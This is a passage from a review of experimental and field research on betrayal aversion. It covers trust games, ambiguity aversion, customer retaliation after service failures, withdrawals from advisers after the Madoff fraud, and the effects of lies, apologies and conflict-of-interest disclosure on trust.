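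Across all six countries, the average MAP was 0.55 in the trust game and 0.40 in the risky dictator game, a gap of 0.15. The last column of the table below shows *b*, calculated from each country's averages.

| | MAP, person decides | MAP, chance decides | Gap (points) | Agents who honoured trust | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 8 | 35% | 0.16 |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 9 | 29% | 0.21 |
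| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 11 | 28% | 0.22 |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 16 | 46% | 0.31 |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 22 | 29% | 0.48 |
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 25 | 32% | 0.89 |

The gap was not statistically significant in Brazil or China, but the samples were too small to show that people there are indifferent to betrayal. In China, only 21 principals played each of the two games, and their answers are compatible with no gap or with one as large as the six-country average. The ranking of countries is also uncertain, since only Oman's gap differed significantly from that of the whole sample. Oman's implied *b* is nearly twice the American one, although their gaps are only 3 points apart, because each extra point implies a larger betrayal cost when the MAP is already high.

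The result for Brazil shows why it is useful to separate betrayal aversion from pessimism. Surveys rank Brazilians among the least trusting people in the world, yet their gap was the smallest of the six countries. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that low trust in surveys may partly reflect low expectations of other people. A Brazilian who expects most strangers to cheat could refuse to trust them without finding betrayal especially painful. Similarly, women asked for better odds than men in both games, but the gap was about the same, at 14 points for women and 15 for men.

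A second American sample gives reason to doubt the 22-point figure. *Status and distrust* (Hong and Bohnet, 2007) used the same payoffs with new participants from the Boston area and found average MAPs of 0.46 in the trust game and 0.39 in the risky dictator game. The gap was only 7 points, which implies a *b* of about 0.13. This study had 131 principals in the two games, compared with 60 in the original, so its result deserves at least as much weight. Unlike in the original, players knew their partner's sex, but it had no significant effect on their answers.

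Hong and Bohnet were mainly interested in social status. They expected people from groups with more power in American society to dislike being vulnerable to someone else, and found larger gaps among white people, Protestants and people over 30 than among others. The evidence is weak, because only five people over 30 played the risky dictator game and the differences by race and religion were not significant at the usual level. Men and women did not differ significantly.

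### Strangers who meet once

All these games were anonymous, and partners played together only once. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, explain that experimenters do this to exclude other motives, such as wanting a partner to behave well in the next round. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes much of the context of a betrayal in ordinary life.

A principal who ends up with 8 points cannot take money from the agent, complain or warn anyone. The gap therefore measures her reluctance to trust, not how harshly she would punish a betrayal. Being able to punish might also have made her more willing to trust, since it could deter the agent or give her some satisfaction afterwards. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that the gap might have other causes, such as a dislike of giving up control, but favoured betrayal costs partly because employers in other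 experiments had paid to punish workers who shirked. That evidence is indirect because it concerns punishment rather than reluctance to trust.

Since the game ends after one decision, the principal also cannot act on what she learns about the agent. A client who catches her adviser cheating has to decide whether to keep using the adviser, but the trust game doesn't include that choice.

The players also had no relationship before the game. The agent had promised nothing, owed the principal no duty, and chose between the two options without knowing whether she would trust, so taking 22 points was a mild betrayal. People might feel much worse about being cheated by an adviser they have relied on for years, in which case *b* would be larger. But someone with a trusted adviser may rarely think about betrayal, so a large *b* might have little influence on her decisions. The second player was also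 always human, and people may not respond the same way to a machine.

A principal could lose at most $2 by trusting, and everyone received $10 for taking part. Bohnet and colleagues nevertheless extend their findings to much higher stakes, suggesting that a political leader would rather face a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being killed by a subordinate. By their formula, this preference requires a *b* above 0.25. The estimate of 0.33 is high enough, but only if a ratio measured with students playing for small sums also holds for assassination.

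## The dispute over what trust games measure, 2011 to 2023

A 2009 review, *On the economics and biology of trust*, cited betrayal aversion as part of the evidence that trust is more than a kind of gambling. Since then, several research teams have tested Bohnet and Zeckhauser's finding that people are less willing to take a risk on another person than on chance. Some found a smaller gap, some found none, and some found that people would rather rely on a stranger than on a lottery.

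### Trusting against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) made the most direct challenge in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*. In their trust game at Cornell University, a principal could keep $5, which left the agent with nothing, or hand it to the agent. If the principal handed it over, the experimenters increased it to $20, and the agent either returned $10 or kept it all.

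The agents had made their decisions weeks earlier. The experimenters sorted them into groups so that they could truthfully tell 40 principals that their chance of meeting an honest agent was 80%, and 35 others that it was 46%. Each principal also decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn with the same odds and prizes.

| Chance of the good outcome | Trusted the agent | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
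| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

At 46%, trusting and gambling both paid $4.60 on average, less than the $5 the principals already had. Most of them trusted anyway, about twice as many as gambled. The difference at 80% was not significant.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning accept that being cheated feels worse than losing a bet, but argue that people also hate to show a stranger that they distrust him, even anonymously, and will give up money to avoid it. They call this principled trustfulness. On their account, a principal who states a minimum acceptable probability (MAP) doesn't feel this pressure, because she is setting terms for a group of possible partners rather than refusing a particular person. In another of their experiments, more than 60% of principals trusted when they already had a partner, but about 35% did when they would get a partner only if they handed over the money.

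Generosity seems to explain little of why principals trusted the agent more often than they bet on the urn. It could have played a part because refusing to trust left the agent with nothing, whereas in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game it left him with $10, and the bet on the urn had no second person to be generous to. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested this in a further experiment, in which 57% of participants trusted an agent and 25% bet on a coin flip. When the coin flip also gave another participant the same payoffs as the agent in the trust game, 28% bet on it.

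Their own explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly either. If refusing a partner feels bad by a fixed amount, *g*, and betrayal feels bad by its usual amount, *b*, then trusting is more attractive than an equivalent gamble when *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, where *p* is the chance that the agent is honest. The right-hand side shrinks as honesty becomes more likely, so trusting should have had its largest advantage over gambling at 80%, but there the advantage disappeared. The principals seem to have paid less attention to the odds when a person was involved, since moving from 46% to 80% raised gambling by 49 points and trusting by only 16.

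With 75 principals, some of this could be noise, but a much larger follow-up reached a similar conclusion. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, ran two studies with 841 participants in total and several sets of prizes. Participants saw chances of winning with the same average and spread in the trust game and the lottery. Neither study showed betrayal aversion, and participants again took more risks with a person than with a lottery.

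This is strong evidence that betrayal aversion doesn't usually stop people from trusting strangers in a simple yes-or-no choice. It is weaker evidence that people don't mind betrayal, because such a choice shows only whether the fear of being cheated outweighs the discomfort of refusing. In ordinary life, which of the two is stronger may depend on how the choice arises. A customer has to reject a salesperson's advice to his face, but she can decide not to enter the shop without offending anyone.

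### Unknown odds

Another objection concerns ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose probabilities are unknown. Principals in the original trust game did not know what share of agents was honest. Bohnet and colleagues argued that this couldn't affect the principals' answers, because a principal's forecast of that share has no bearing on her cutoff.

Li and colleagues reply that only a perfectly rational player would answer as if she knew the share before choosing. The principal chooses her MAP before she learns the share, so she may see her answer as one gamble with unknown chances of getting $15, getting $8, or keeping her $10.

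A player who thinks this way can give a different answer. Suppose the good outcome has a utility of 1, the bad outcome 0 and the sure payoff 0.40. Suppose also that the player dislikes uncertainty so much that she treats the probability of getting a given utility or more as if it were squared. If she knows that 65% of agents are honest, trusting is worth 0.65², or about 0.42. This is more than the sure payoff, so she trusts.

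Now suppose she thinks the share is equally likely to be 65% or 10%, and considers writing 0.60. This gives her a 32.5% chance of the good outcome and a 50% chance of the sure payoff, so she has an 82.5% chance of getting at least the sure payoff. Squaring 0.325 gives the good outcome a weight of 0.106. Squaring 0.825 gives 0.681, and subtracting 0.106 leaves the sure payoff a weight of 0.575. The plan is worth 0.106 + 0.575 × 0.40, or about 0.34. Writing a number above 0.65 guarantees her the sure payoff of 0.40, so she does that, even though she would trust at a known 65%.

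Her answer now depends on her forecast, which the MAP method was supposed to prevent, and does not depend on *b*. If participants expected a lower chance of a good outcome from strangers than from a sealed number of unknown origin, a gap could appear without any betrayal aversion.

The bias could also have made the measured gap too small, if the principals were pessimistic about strangers. An experiment in Polipciuc's dissertation, *An exploration of trust, betrayal, & social identity* (2023), showed that people tend to state lower MAPs when their prospects are worse. The ambiguity critique therefore shows that the original numbers are unreliable, but not that they are too high.

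Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use MAPs, with 248 students in Rotterdam. Each student considered bets on three possible events. Some bet on which letter was on a hidden card, others on which of three snacks an anonymous partner would pick, and the rest on which of three divisions of money a partner would choose in a trust game. The experimenters compared each bet with a lottery for the same €15 prize and adjusted the lottery's odds until the student had no clear preference between the two.

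Someone who doesn't mind ambiguity should value a bet on one of three events and a bet on the other two as if their chances added up to 100%. With the card, students on average treated a bet on one letter like a 33% chance and a bet on two letters like a 60% chance, for a total of 93%. The total was 99% for the snacks and 105% for the trust game. These last two totals didn't differ significantly from 100% or from each other.

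The students disliked unknown odds when they came from a card but not when they came from a person, and it made no clear difference whether that person was choosing a snack or deciding whether to be selfish. Li and colleagues conclude that people treat human choices in general differently from chance, an effect they call social ambiguity, and that betrayal adds no further aversion. But this cannot simply explain the original gap, because the Rotterdam students were more comfortable with uncertainty about people, while the Boston principals wanted better odds when a person decided the outcome.

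The trust game did make students less sensitive to differences in likelihood. They tended to treat their partner's likely and unlikely choices as if both were closer to fifty-fifty. Someone who does this would rather rely on a partner than on a card when a good outcome is unlikely, and on the card when it is likely. The Cornell principals behaved much the same way at 46% and 80%, although they knew the odds.

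The bets are a limited test of betrayal aversion. A student could bet that her partner would be selfish and win €15 if he was. The partner also made his choice regardless of whether she took the bet or the lottery, so any distress she felt about his selfishness would have come with both options and not affected which one she chose. The experiment is a good measure of how people feel about uncertainty over a partner's choice, but we may learn little from it about how much they mind losing money because of that choice. Researchers who compared people with machines in 2025 also controlled for ambiguity.

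### Not finding out

If betrayal hurts mainly because people learn about it, they should trust more when they can't find out. Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, tested this with a game in which a principal could give each player $5 or trust the agent. The agent could then split $30 evenly or betray her by keeping $28 and leaving her $2.

In the ordinary version, 65% of principals trusted. In another version, a computer paid each principal who trusted according to a random draw from all the agents' decisions, while her agent was still paid according to his own decision. The odds were the same, but a principal who got $2 learned only that some agent had been dishonest, not whether hers had. In this version, 92% trusted. When principals could choose between the two methods, all of them trusted. One who chose the computer said he would have felt "offended" if a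 person had betrayed him.

The possibility of finding out therefore seemed to reduce trust by a little under a third. The design avoids several problems with the MAP comparison, because nobody had to state a cutoff and the money came from the same agents' decisions in both versions. But the principals in the ordinary version had not read the explanation of the computer's draw. When Aimone and Houser reran that version with the explanation and matching quiz questions, 85% trusted, which was not significantly below 92%. Even with both runs of the ordinary version combined, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The true effect could well be closer to the 7-point gap in the second run than to the 27-point gap in the first.

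The agents in these sessions did not know that some principals would never find out whether they had been betrayed. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) tested what would happen if agents knew this, by having all players hear both sets of instructions in the same room. The share of agents who betrayed trust rose from 66% to 85%. The average return from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, less than the sure $5 from not trusting, and only 59% of principals trusted.

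| | Agents who betrayed | Principals who trusted | Principal's average expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals can find out (first run) | 66% | 65% | $5.90 |
| Principals can't find out, agents don't know this | 66% | 92% | $6.27 |
| Principals can't find out, agents know this | 85% | 59% | $4.36 |

Betrayal aversion may therefore protect people as well as discourage them from trusting. Some agents seem to behave honestly because they don't want to hurt a particular person, and they lose that reason once they know she won't feel betrayed. The protection extends to principals who don't mind betrayal, as long as agents can't tell them apart from those who do. A rule that spares people from finding out they were betrayed could leave them worse off by making betrayal more common.

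The agents may have had another reason to behave worse, however. Under the computer's draw, an agent's decision went into a pool and no longer settled what his own partner earned, so he may have felt less responsible for her loss as well as less worried about her feelings. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, also found that more agents cheated when the experimenters obscured the betrayal but kept the monetary payoffs the same, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke.

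### Malice or loss of control

A principal who wants better odds from a person than from chance may fear bad intentions, or she may simply dislike letting someone else decide her outcome. Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 158 undergraduates at Bocconi University in Milan. The payoffs were the same as in the original trust game, and each principal stated a MAP for one of four situations.

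In one situation, the agent knowingly chose between the fair and the selfish outcome. In two others, the agent picked one of 17 cells without seeing which outcome it contained. Some of these agents knew what was at stake, and others didn't know they were in a game. In the fourth, a random device picked the cell.

| What settles the outcome | Average MAP |
|---|---|
| An agent who chooses knowingly | 0.54 |
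| An agent who picks blindly and doesn't know about the game | 0.50 |
| A random device | 0.47 |
| An agent who picks blindly but knows the possible payoffs | 0.37 |

Only the human agent who chose knowingly led principals to set a significantly higher minimum acceptable probability (MAP) than they set for the random device. If principals just disliked giving up control, their MAP should have been higher in all three situations with a human agent. The results also count against uncertainty about human actions as the explanation, because principals treated an agent who was unaware of the game much like the device.

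The lowest figure means that principals were more willing to rely on someone who wanted the selfish outcome but couldn't aim for it than on a machine with no preferences, the opposite of what Butler and Miller had predicted. With about 40 principals in each situation, the result needs repeating before anyone draws strong conclusions from it. The basic gap of 7 points was itself only just significant, on a one-sided test.

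*Testing the causes of betrayal aversion* (Humphrey and Mondorf, 2021) investigated the same question, and an early version favoured the loss-of-control explanation. In that version, the agent determined the outcome by guessing whether the principal's birth year was odd or even. Butler and Miller object that birth years are not evenly spread within a university class, so a principal might think a student could guess better than chance, and could still suspect the agent of aiming for the selfish outcome. They add that the treatments took place on different days.

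An experiment by Polipciuc and Strobel, included in Polipciuc's dissertation, also supports the intentions explanation. Participants wanted better odds from a person than from chance when the two players' interests conflicted, but not when both players gained from the same choice. If they simply disliked giving up control, they should have wanted better odds from a person in both cases.

### Dividing trust into parts

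Even if betrayal aversion is real, it may explain few actual decisions. Suppose a principal would accept a random draw with a 40% chance of a good outcome, but would trust a person only if the chance were at least 55%. Betrayal aversion changes her decision only if she expects between 40% and 55% of strangers to be honest. If she expects 30%, she would refuse even without betrayal aversion, and if she expects 70%, she trusts despite it.

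In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much each motive contributes to trust. Engelmann's preregistered plan (2019) called for 200 participants to play a trust game and then make a series of similar choices settled by a draw from an urn. One urn would contain the other participants' actual decisions and another a random mix. Some choices would affect another participant, sometimes the one whose decision was drawn, and others would not. Comparing choices that differ in only one of these respects shows how much the corresponding motive matters.

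Beliefs about other people's honesty were a key driver of trust. The other motives, including betrayal aversion, mattered only when those beliefs were optimistic enough. *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) describes an earlier report of the results, in which betrayal aversion had a separate effect only when people were more optimistic than they normally are.

Polipciuc also ran two experiments with first-year students, seven months apart, to see whether people are less afraid of betrayal by members of their own group. Both used MAPs, but participants facing a random draw knew that it came from real agents' decisions, so they had no reason to expect different odds. In the first experiment, the average MAP was 61% when a person decided and 53% when chance did, a difference that was not quite significant. In the second, the averages were 58% and 62%, so the earlier gap did not recur.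 Betrayal aversion did not depend on whether the agent belonged to the student's own group.

These experiments also have weaknesses. Participants earned tickets for a prize draw instead of cash, and the analysis of the first experiment excluded about two thirds of the principals for misunderstanding the rules. In the second, the researchers corrected misunderstandings in person and kept everyone in the analysis. The gap vanished mainly because students became more cautious about the random draw, which is hard to explain as a change in their feelings about betrayal.

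### How large is the effect?

In Polipciuc's review of earlier work, most studies that kept the odds equal and told participants so did not find a significant role for betrayal aversion. The review names two exceptions, but neither is very secure. The effect in the "not knowing" experiment shrank when the instructions matched, and the study by Polipciuc and Strobel shares some of its data with the first of the two student experiments.

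Later MAP studies also found gaps, but smaller than in the original Boston sample. The last column below gives *b*, calculated with the same formula as before.

| | MAP, person decides | MAP, chance decides | Gap (points) | Implied *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues, six countries | 0.55 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Hong and Bohnet | 0.46 | 0.39 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Butler and Miller | 0.54 | 0.47 | 7 | 0.15 |
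| Polipciuc, first experiment | 0.61 | 0.53 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Polipciuc, second experiment | 0.58 | 0.62 | −4 | −0.09 |

A reasonable estimate of the average *b* for strangers playing for small sums is between 0 and 0.2, though the method is quite uncertain and people differ widely. At 0.15, the betrayal cost of the headphone shopper's $40 overpayment would be about $6, not $13. With a one-in-ten chance of a hidden commission, her expected loss would be $4.60, compared with $4 if she cared only about money. Her estimate of how often hidden commissions distort the advice would affect her decision far more than the betrayal cost would.

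Fear of deliberate selfishness has better support as the cause of betrayal aversion than ambiguity aversion or a general dislike of giving up control. But the evidence comes from small experiments, and the minimum acceptable probability (MAP) may be a poor way to detect the trait. *Conditional cooperation and betrayal aversion* (2017) compared the usual game with a questionnaire about imagined scenarios. The questionnaire's measure of betrayal aversion was clearly related to people's willingness to cooperate only if others do, but the game's measure was not. Either the game fails to measure something real, or people describe themselves as more sensitive to betrayal than they are when money is at stake.

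## How betrayed customers and clients retaliate, leave and return, 2004 to 2018

In the trust games, a principal met a stranger once and could do nothing about a betrayal afterwards. Customers, by contrast, often have a history with the firm that lets them down, and they can complain, demand money, warn other people or take their business elsewhere. Marketing researchers have studied these reactions partly by surveying people who had complained. Such surveys capture real grievances but give researchers less control than laboratory experiments.

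### Airline passengers who wanted to get even

Grégoire and Fisher (2008), in *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, asked why loyal customers try to punish a firm when they have nothing material to gain. They surveyed a national sample of airline passengers who had complained to a consumer agency. Each passenger had experienced a service failure and then a poor attempt by the airline to fix it.

The researchers measured betrayal by the passengers' own reports, separately from anger and dissatisfaction. This sense of betrayal is broader than harm done to serve another interest. A passenger could feel betrayed when an airline won't pay for a lost suitcase, whether the airline is protecting its profits or just has a chaotic claims office.

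Passengers were more inclined to retaliate and to demand reparation when an unfair outcome was combined with an unfair procedure or disrespectful staff. Feelings of betrayal seemed to explain this, because the combination had no clear effect of its own once Grégoire and Fisher accounted for how betrayed the passengers felt.

Passengers who felt betrayed were somewhat more likely to stop flying with the airline, but betrayal predicted leaving less strongly than it predicted retaliation and demands for reparation. Dissatisfaction and the severity of the original failure predicted leaving slightly better than betrayal did, and anger didn't predict it at all. The measure of leaving was not very reliable, though, and some passengers may have had no other airline to fly with. Even so, the results suggest that a firm cannot judge how betrayed its customers feel by counting how many leave.

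Most earlier research had found that a good relationship softens a customer's reaction to poor service. In this survey, customers who had been closer to the airline felt more betrayed by the same unfairness. Marketing researchers call this the "love becomes hate" effect. Grégoire and Fisher did not find it for anger or dissatisfaction, so close customers were not simply more upset about everything.

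A close relationship may still help a firm that could not have prevented the failure. In *The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation*, Grégoire and Fisher (2006) hypothesized that close customers want to retaliate less than others when they think the firm had little control over the failure, an effect called "love is blind", but more when they think it had a lot. This resembles the trembling-hand game, in which people punished unintended harm more when the other player had some control over it. A long-standing user of the shopping assistant might be quicker than a new one to forgive a random glitch, but slower to forgive a hidden commission.

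Everyone in the airline survey had complained to an agency, so it provides little evidence about customers who were annoyed but left without complaining. It also measured feelings and reactions at the same time, so a passenger who had already spent weeks fighting an airline might have described herself as betrayed partly to make sense of the effort.

Customers also react to what they think the firm intended. In a 2013 paper, Joireman, Tripp and colleagues studied the same sequence of a failure followed by a failed remedy, which they call a double deviation. Hollenbeck writes in *WSU Marketing Research Cited as ‘Central Hub of Knowledge’* that customers leaned towards revenge when they thought the firm had negative motives or was trying to take advantage of them.

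Customers usually have to guess at these motives, so even an innocent provider could provoke revenge. The headphone shopper might retaliate if she received a form letter in reply to her complaint and took it as a sign that the provider had something to hide.

### Revenge fades and avoidance grows

*When Customer Love Turns into Lasting Hate* (2009) studied people who had complained about firms online. It combined an experiment with a separate survey that followed complainers over time, since a single survey cannot show how long these feelings last. The survey distinguished a desire for revenge (wanting to hurt the firm) from a desire for avoidance (wanting nothing more to do with it). Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux summarise the research in *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014).

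Customers' desire for revenge decreased over time, while their desire to avoid the firm increased, so the two cannot be measures of a single bad feeling that slowly wears off. A firm that tracked only hostile posts would see fewer of them and might conclude that its customers had forgiven it, when they were becoming less likely to come back.

Avoidance may grow when nothing new has happened because customers find another supplier and have less and less reason to return. It may also grow because they stop seeing how the firm behaves, so they can't discover that it has improved. Either explanation would make avoidance last even if customers were no longer angry.

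Close customers lost their desire for revenge more slowly than other customers, and their desire to avoid the firm grew faster. But in the follow-up experiment, where the firm offered an apology and compensation after an online complaint, Grégoire and colleagues found that close customers were more responsive to any level of effort to make amends. Perhaps they were hurt because they thought the firm valued them, and a decent response suggests that it does. The experiment tested recovery separately from the survey, so it is less clear that an apology would still work after the desire to avoid the firm has been growing for months.

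Making amends may also work only the first time or two. A later study, *Double jeopardy*, examined online complainants who had experienced different numbers of failures. If they had experienced few or none beyond the original complaint, a conciliatory reply from the firm had a lasting benefit for both close and distant customers. After several failures, the same kind of reply did nothing for distant customers and made close ones more vengeful.

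These studies mostly measure what customers want to do, and a wish to avoid a firm could come from resentment or from expecting the firm to behave badly in future. *Causes and consequences of grudge‐holding in service relationships* tried to separate the two, and found that loss of trust no longer explained why people wanted to retaliate or avoid communicating with the firm once it accounted for grudges. If this is right, persuading a customer that the firm is now reliable may not be enough to bring her back. The evidence is fairly weak, because participants responded to imagined scenarios, and people may overestimate how long they would stay resentful.

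### Leaving advisers who had done nothing wrong

Customers can also lose trust in firms that never harmed them. In December 2008, the authorities uncovered a Ponzi scheme in which the investment adviser Bernard Madoff paid existing investors with money from new ones instead of profits. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) studied whether the scandal led people to withdraw money from other American investment advisers.

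Nearly every adviser lost money after December 2008, because the financial crisis was under way. To isolate the effect of Madoff's fraud, the researchers used the locations of his victims. From court documents, they identified 10,276 victims and their addresses, which were concentrated in places such as southeast Florida and the area between Philadelphia and Boston. The researchers then compared the change in assets between 2006–07 and 2009–10 at advisers whose clients lived near many victims with the change at advisers whose clients lived near few.

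This method is called difference-in-differences. If assets fell by 20% in places with few victims and by 25% in places with many, the researchers would attribute the extra 5 percentage points to the fraud, since the crisis presumably accounts for the 20% that both groups lost. They wanted to study people who had not lost savings to Madoff, because those who had would have had less to invest anyway. They therefore excluded Madoff's own firm and any adviser alleged to have invested with it, which left 3,951 advisers.

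| Comparison | Estimated effect of the fraud |
|---|---|
| Assets of advisers with at least one victim, on average, in the ZIP codes of their offices | About 7% lower |
| Assets of advisers with many victims in their clients' states* | 4.9% lower |
| Chance that such an adviser went out of business in 2009 or 2010* | 1.2 points higher, compared with 2.7% overall |
| Bank deposits in ZIP codes with at least one victim | About 4% higher |

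*For each increase of one standard deviation in victims per head.

Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients withdrew about $363 billion because of the fraud and put at least 27% of it in banks. The court ordered restitution of $17 billion, so the victims' own losses can explain less than 5% of the withdrawals. The total is much less certain than the local comparisons because it applies an average effect to the whole industry. Other versions of the calculation give $318 billion to $430 billion. The estimate could also be too low, because the fraud was national news and clients in places with few victims may have withdrawn money too.

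The main weakness of the design is that Madoff did not choose victims at random. Many were older, wealthy and Jewish, and people in their communities might have reacted more cautiously to the crisis even without the fraud. The researchers therefore matched advisers in areas with similar age, income, wealth and religious composition, and found slightly larger effects. They also repeated the comparison for each year from 2002 to 2012. Advisers with more exposure to victims lost unusual amounts of money only after the fraud came to light, and not after the earlier collapse in technology shares. An unrelated local cause would have had to match both the timing of the fraud's exposure and the locations of its victims.

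News of the fraud seems to have spread largely by word of mouth. Bank deposits rose by over 5% in ZIP codes with a victim and by almost 3% where the nearest victim was within 10 miles, but did not rise measurably farther away. Local news would probably have affected a wider area. Withdrawals from advisers were also concentrated in states that had both more victims and a larger Jewish population. However, the researchers had no direct record of what people heard or from whom.

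By 2012, there was no sign that the money was coming back, even though markets had recovered. This fits the growth of avoidance among online complainers, but revenge can't explain it, because the advisers who lost clients had done nothing wrong and leaving them did not hurt Madoff. Clients must either have come to think theft was more likely or become less willing to risk it. Gurun and colleagues accept that changed beliefs about theft could explain their results.

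A simple calculation suggests that changed beliefs mattered more than betrayal aversion. Suppose an honest adviser would earn a client 3% a year more than a bank, and a dishonest one would steal everything. A client who cares only about money should leave when she thinks the yearly chance of theft is above about 2.9%. If she also has a betrayal cost of 0.15, a plausible figure from the trust games, the harm of being robbed grows by 15% of the difference between the good and bad outcomes, and she should leave when the chance is above about 2.5%. Betrayal aversion would change the decision only of clients whose estimates fell between 2.5% and 2.9%, whereas a frightening story about a neighbour could easily move someone's estimate from 1% to 5%. People may feel far more strongly about their life savings than about a few dollars in a laboratory, but the betrayal cost would have to be several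 times larger to matter as much.

The clients do not seem to have estimated the risk very carefully. An adviser with custody can move a client's cash or securities himself, which makes stealing much easier. Yet advisers with custody did not lose significantly more than those without. The researchers suggest that clients may not have understood why custody matters.

Advisers who also offered financial planning were almost completely protected. Gurun and colleagues think this is because planning involves regular personal contact, which builds trust. If so, a close relationship protects an agent when somebody else commits the betrayal, although it made things worse for the airlines that had treated their own customers unfairly. Another possible explanation is that clients felt safer with these advisers because they looked less like Madoff, whose firm did not offer financial planning.

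### What a lie adds to a loss

The field evidence doesn't show which part of a betrayal causes the lasting damage. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated selfish behaviour from lying about it. Its 262 participants played seven rounds of a trust game with what they believed was the same partner. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If she passed it, the experimenters tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

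The partner was in fact a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants learned the partner's choice after each round even if they had kept their money. Half of them received a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds with a false promise to return $12. Before the third round, some participants in each half received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, or both, and the rest received neither.

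The lies worked at first, and by the second round participants who had received the false notes were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money than those who had received no message. The table below shows what happened once the partner began to behave well. The figures come from a statistical model fitted to the participants' choices, and the last column combines two of the researchers' estimates.

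| Round | Effect of earlier lies when no message followed (points) | Effect of a promise if there had been no lies (points) | Effect of a promise after lies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |

Participants who had not been lied to forgave the two selfish rounds fairly quickly. A promise made them forgive much faster, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the sixth round because good behaviour alone was just as convincing. Participants who had been lied to had already seen their partner break two promises. They recovered much more slowly, and another promise did little to help them at the start.

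The researchers conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception. Their model predicts that about 89% of participants would eventually pass their money if the partner had only been selfish, compared with 52% if he had also lied. However, they observed only four rounds of good behaviour before the announced final round, so "never" is an extrapolation. The 36-point gap in the sixth round is better evidence, and it shows that the damage can outlast several honest acts in a row.

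A change in what participants expected the partner to do may be enough to explain the gap. A participant who cares only about money should pass if she thinks the chance of getting $9 back, rather than nothing, is above two thirds. Selfish behaviour alone might be a mistake or a misunderstanding of the game, but selfish behaviour after a false promise is clearly deliberate. A participant who has seen it could reasonably suspect that the partner is being honest now only so that he can take the money again later. Passing also fell sharply in the final round, when the partner would have had no further reason to keep anyone's trust, which suggests that participants considered his incentives as well as his record.

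Lying did not pay for long. Based on the average earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues calculate for the partner, the false notes would have brought in about $7 more over the first two rounds and cost about $10 over the next four. The balance would be different for an agent who could leave with the money after the second round or who had a steady supply of new customers.

This experiment probably makes recovery look easier than it is. Participants could watch the partner behave well without risking anything, but a customer who has left a firm no longer sees how it treats people. For example, a client who had moved all her money to a bank in 2009 would not have been told each year that her old adviser would have been honest.

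### Apologising or denying it

The apology in this experiment had no clear effect on whether participants passed their money, whether or not their partner had lied earlier. The partner said they were very sorry and had "really screwed up", but offered no money and didn't mention the false promises. Offering compensation might have made a difference, as it may have for the online complainers. Kim and colleagues found that apologies helped in some cases, but the apologies they tested also included a promise not to repeat the offence, which may explain much of the benefit.

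Their study concerned an accountant accused of ignorance or dishonesty over a client's tax return. In the first main experiment, 200 students watched the accountant apologise or deny the accusation, then rated her on seven-point scales. The table compares these ratings with those from the pilot study, whose participants did not hear her reply.

| | Before the accusation | After it, with no reply | After an apology | After a denial |
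|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused of ignorance: integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Accused of ignorance: would hire | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Accused of dishonesty: integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Accused of dishonesty: would hire | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

The accountant did better to apologize when accused of ignorance and to deny the charge when accused of dishonesty. People tend to take one dishonest act, but not one mistake, as proof of character, so admitting guilt does more harm when the accusation is dishonesty. Even the better reply generally left her with lower ratings than before the accusation.

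This seems to give a dishonest agent a reason to lie, so in the second experiment 444 students watched the interview and then read an official ruling that the accountant was guilty or innocent. If she was guilty of dishonesty, having denied it lowered her hiring rating from 4.07 to 2.82. But students thought no worse of her integrity if she had lied (2.72) than if she had confessed (2.63), though both ratings were already very low.

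If nobody ever finds out the truth, a guilty agent who denies dishonesty gets a hiring rating 0.88 points higher than if she apologises. If the truth comes out, her rating is 1.25 points lower than if she apologises. Denial therefore gives her the better average rating as long as the chance of exposure is below about 41%. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the two results come from different groups of students. Still, judging by hiring ratings alone, a firm would need to expect a serious risk of exposure before honesty became the better policy.

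Neither experiment fully captures betrayal. The students were deciding whether to hire a stranger who had never harmed them, and her offence was not against the person she worked for. The trust-game participants were harmed by the lies, but the relationship had lasted only a few rounds. Together, the studies suggest that words help most when people still doubt that the agent meant any harm. Once people are sure the harm was deliberate, conduct matters more, and they may need to see a lot of it.

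### Disclosing a conflict beforehand

An adviser could also disclose a conflict of interest before giving advice, so that the client doesn't discover it later. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed that this can leave clients worse off. Participants estimated the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers wanted a high estimate learned about this conflict.

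Advisers exaggerated more when they knew the estimators would learn about their conflict of interest. The estimators allowed for some bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were less accurate than those of people who had not been warned, and their advisers earned more.

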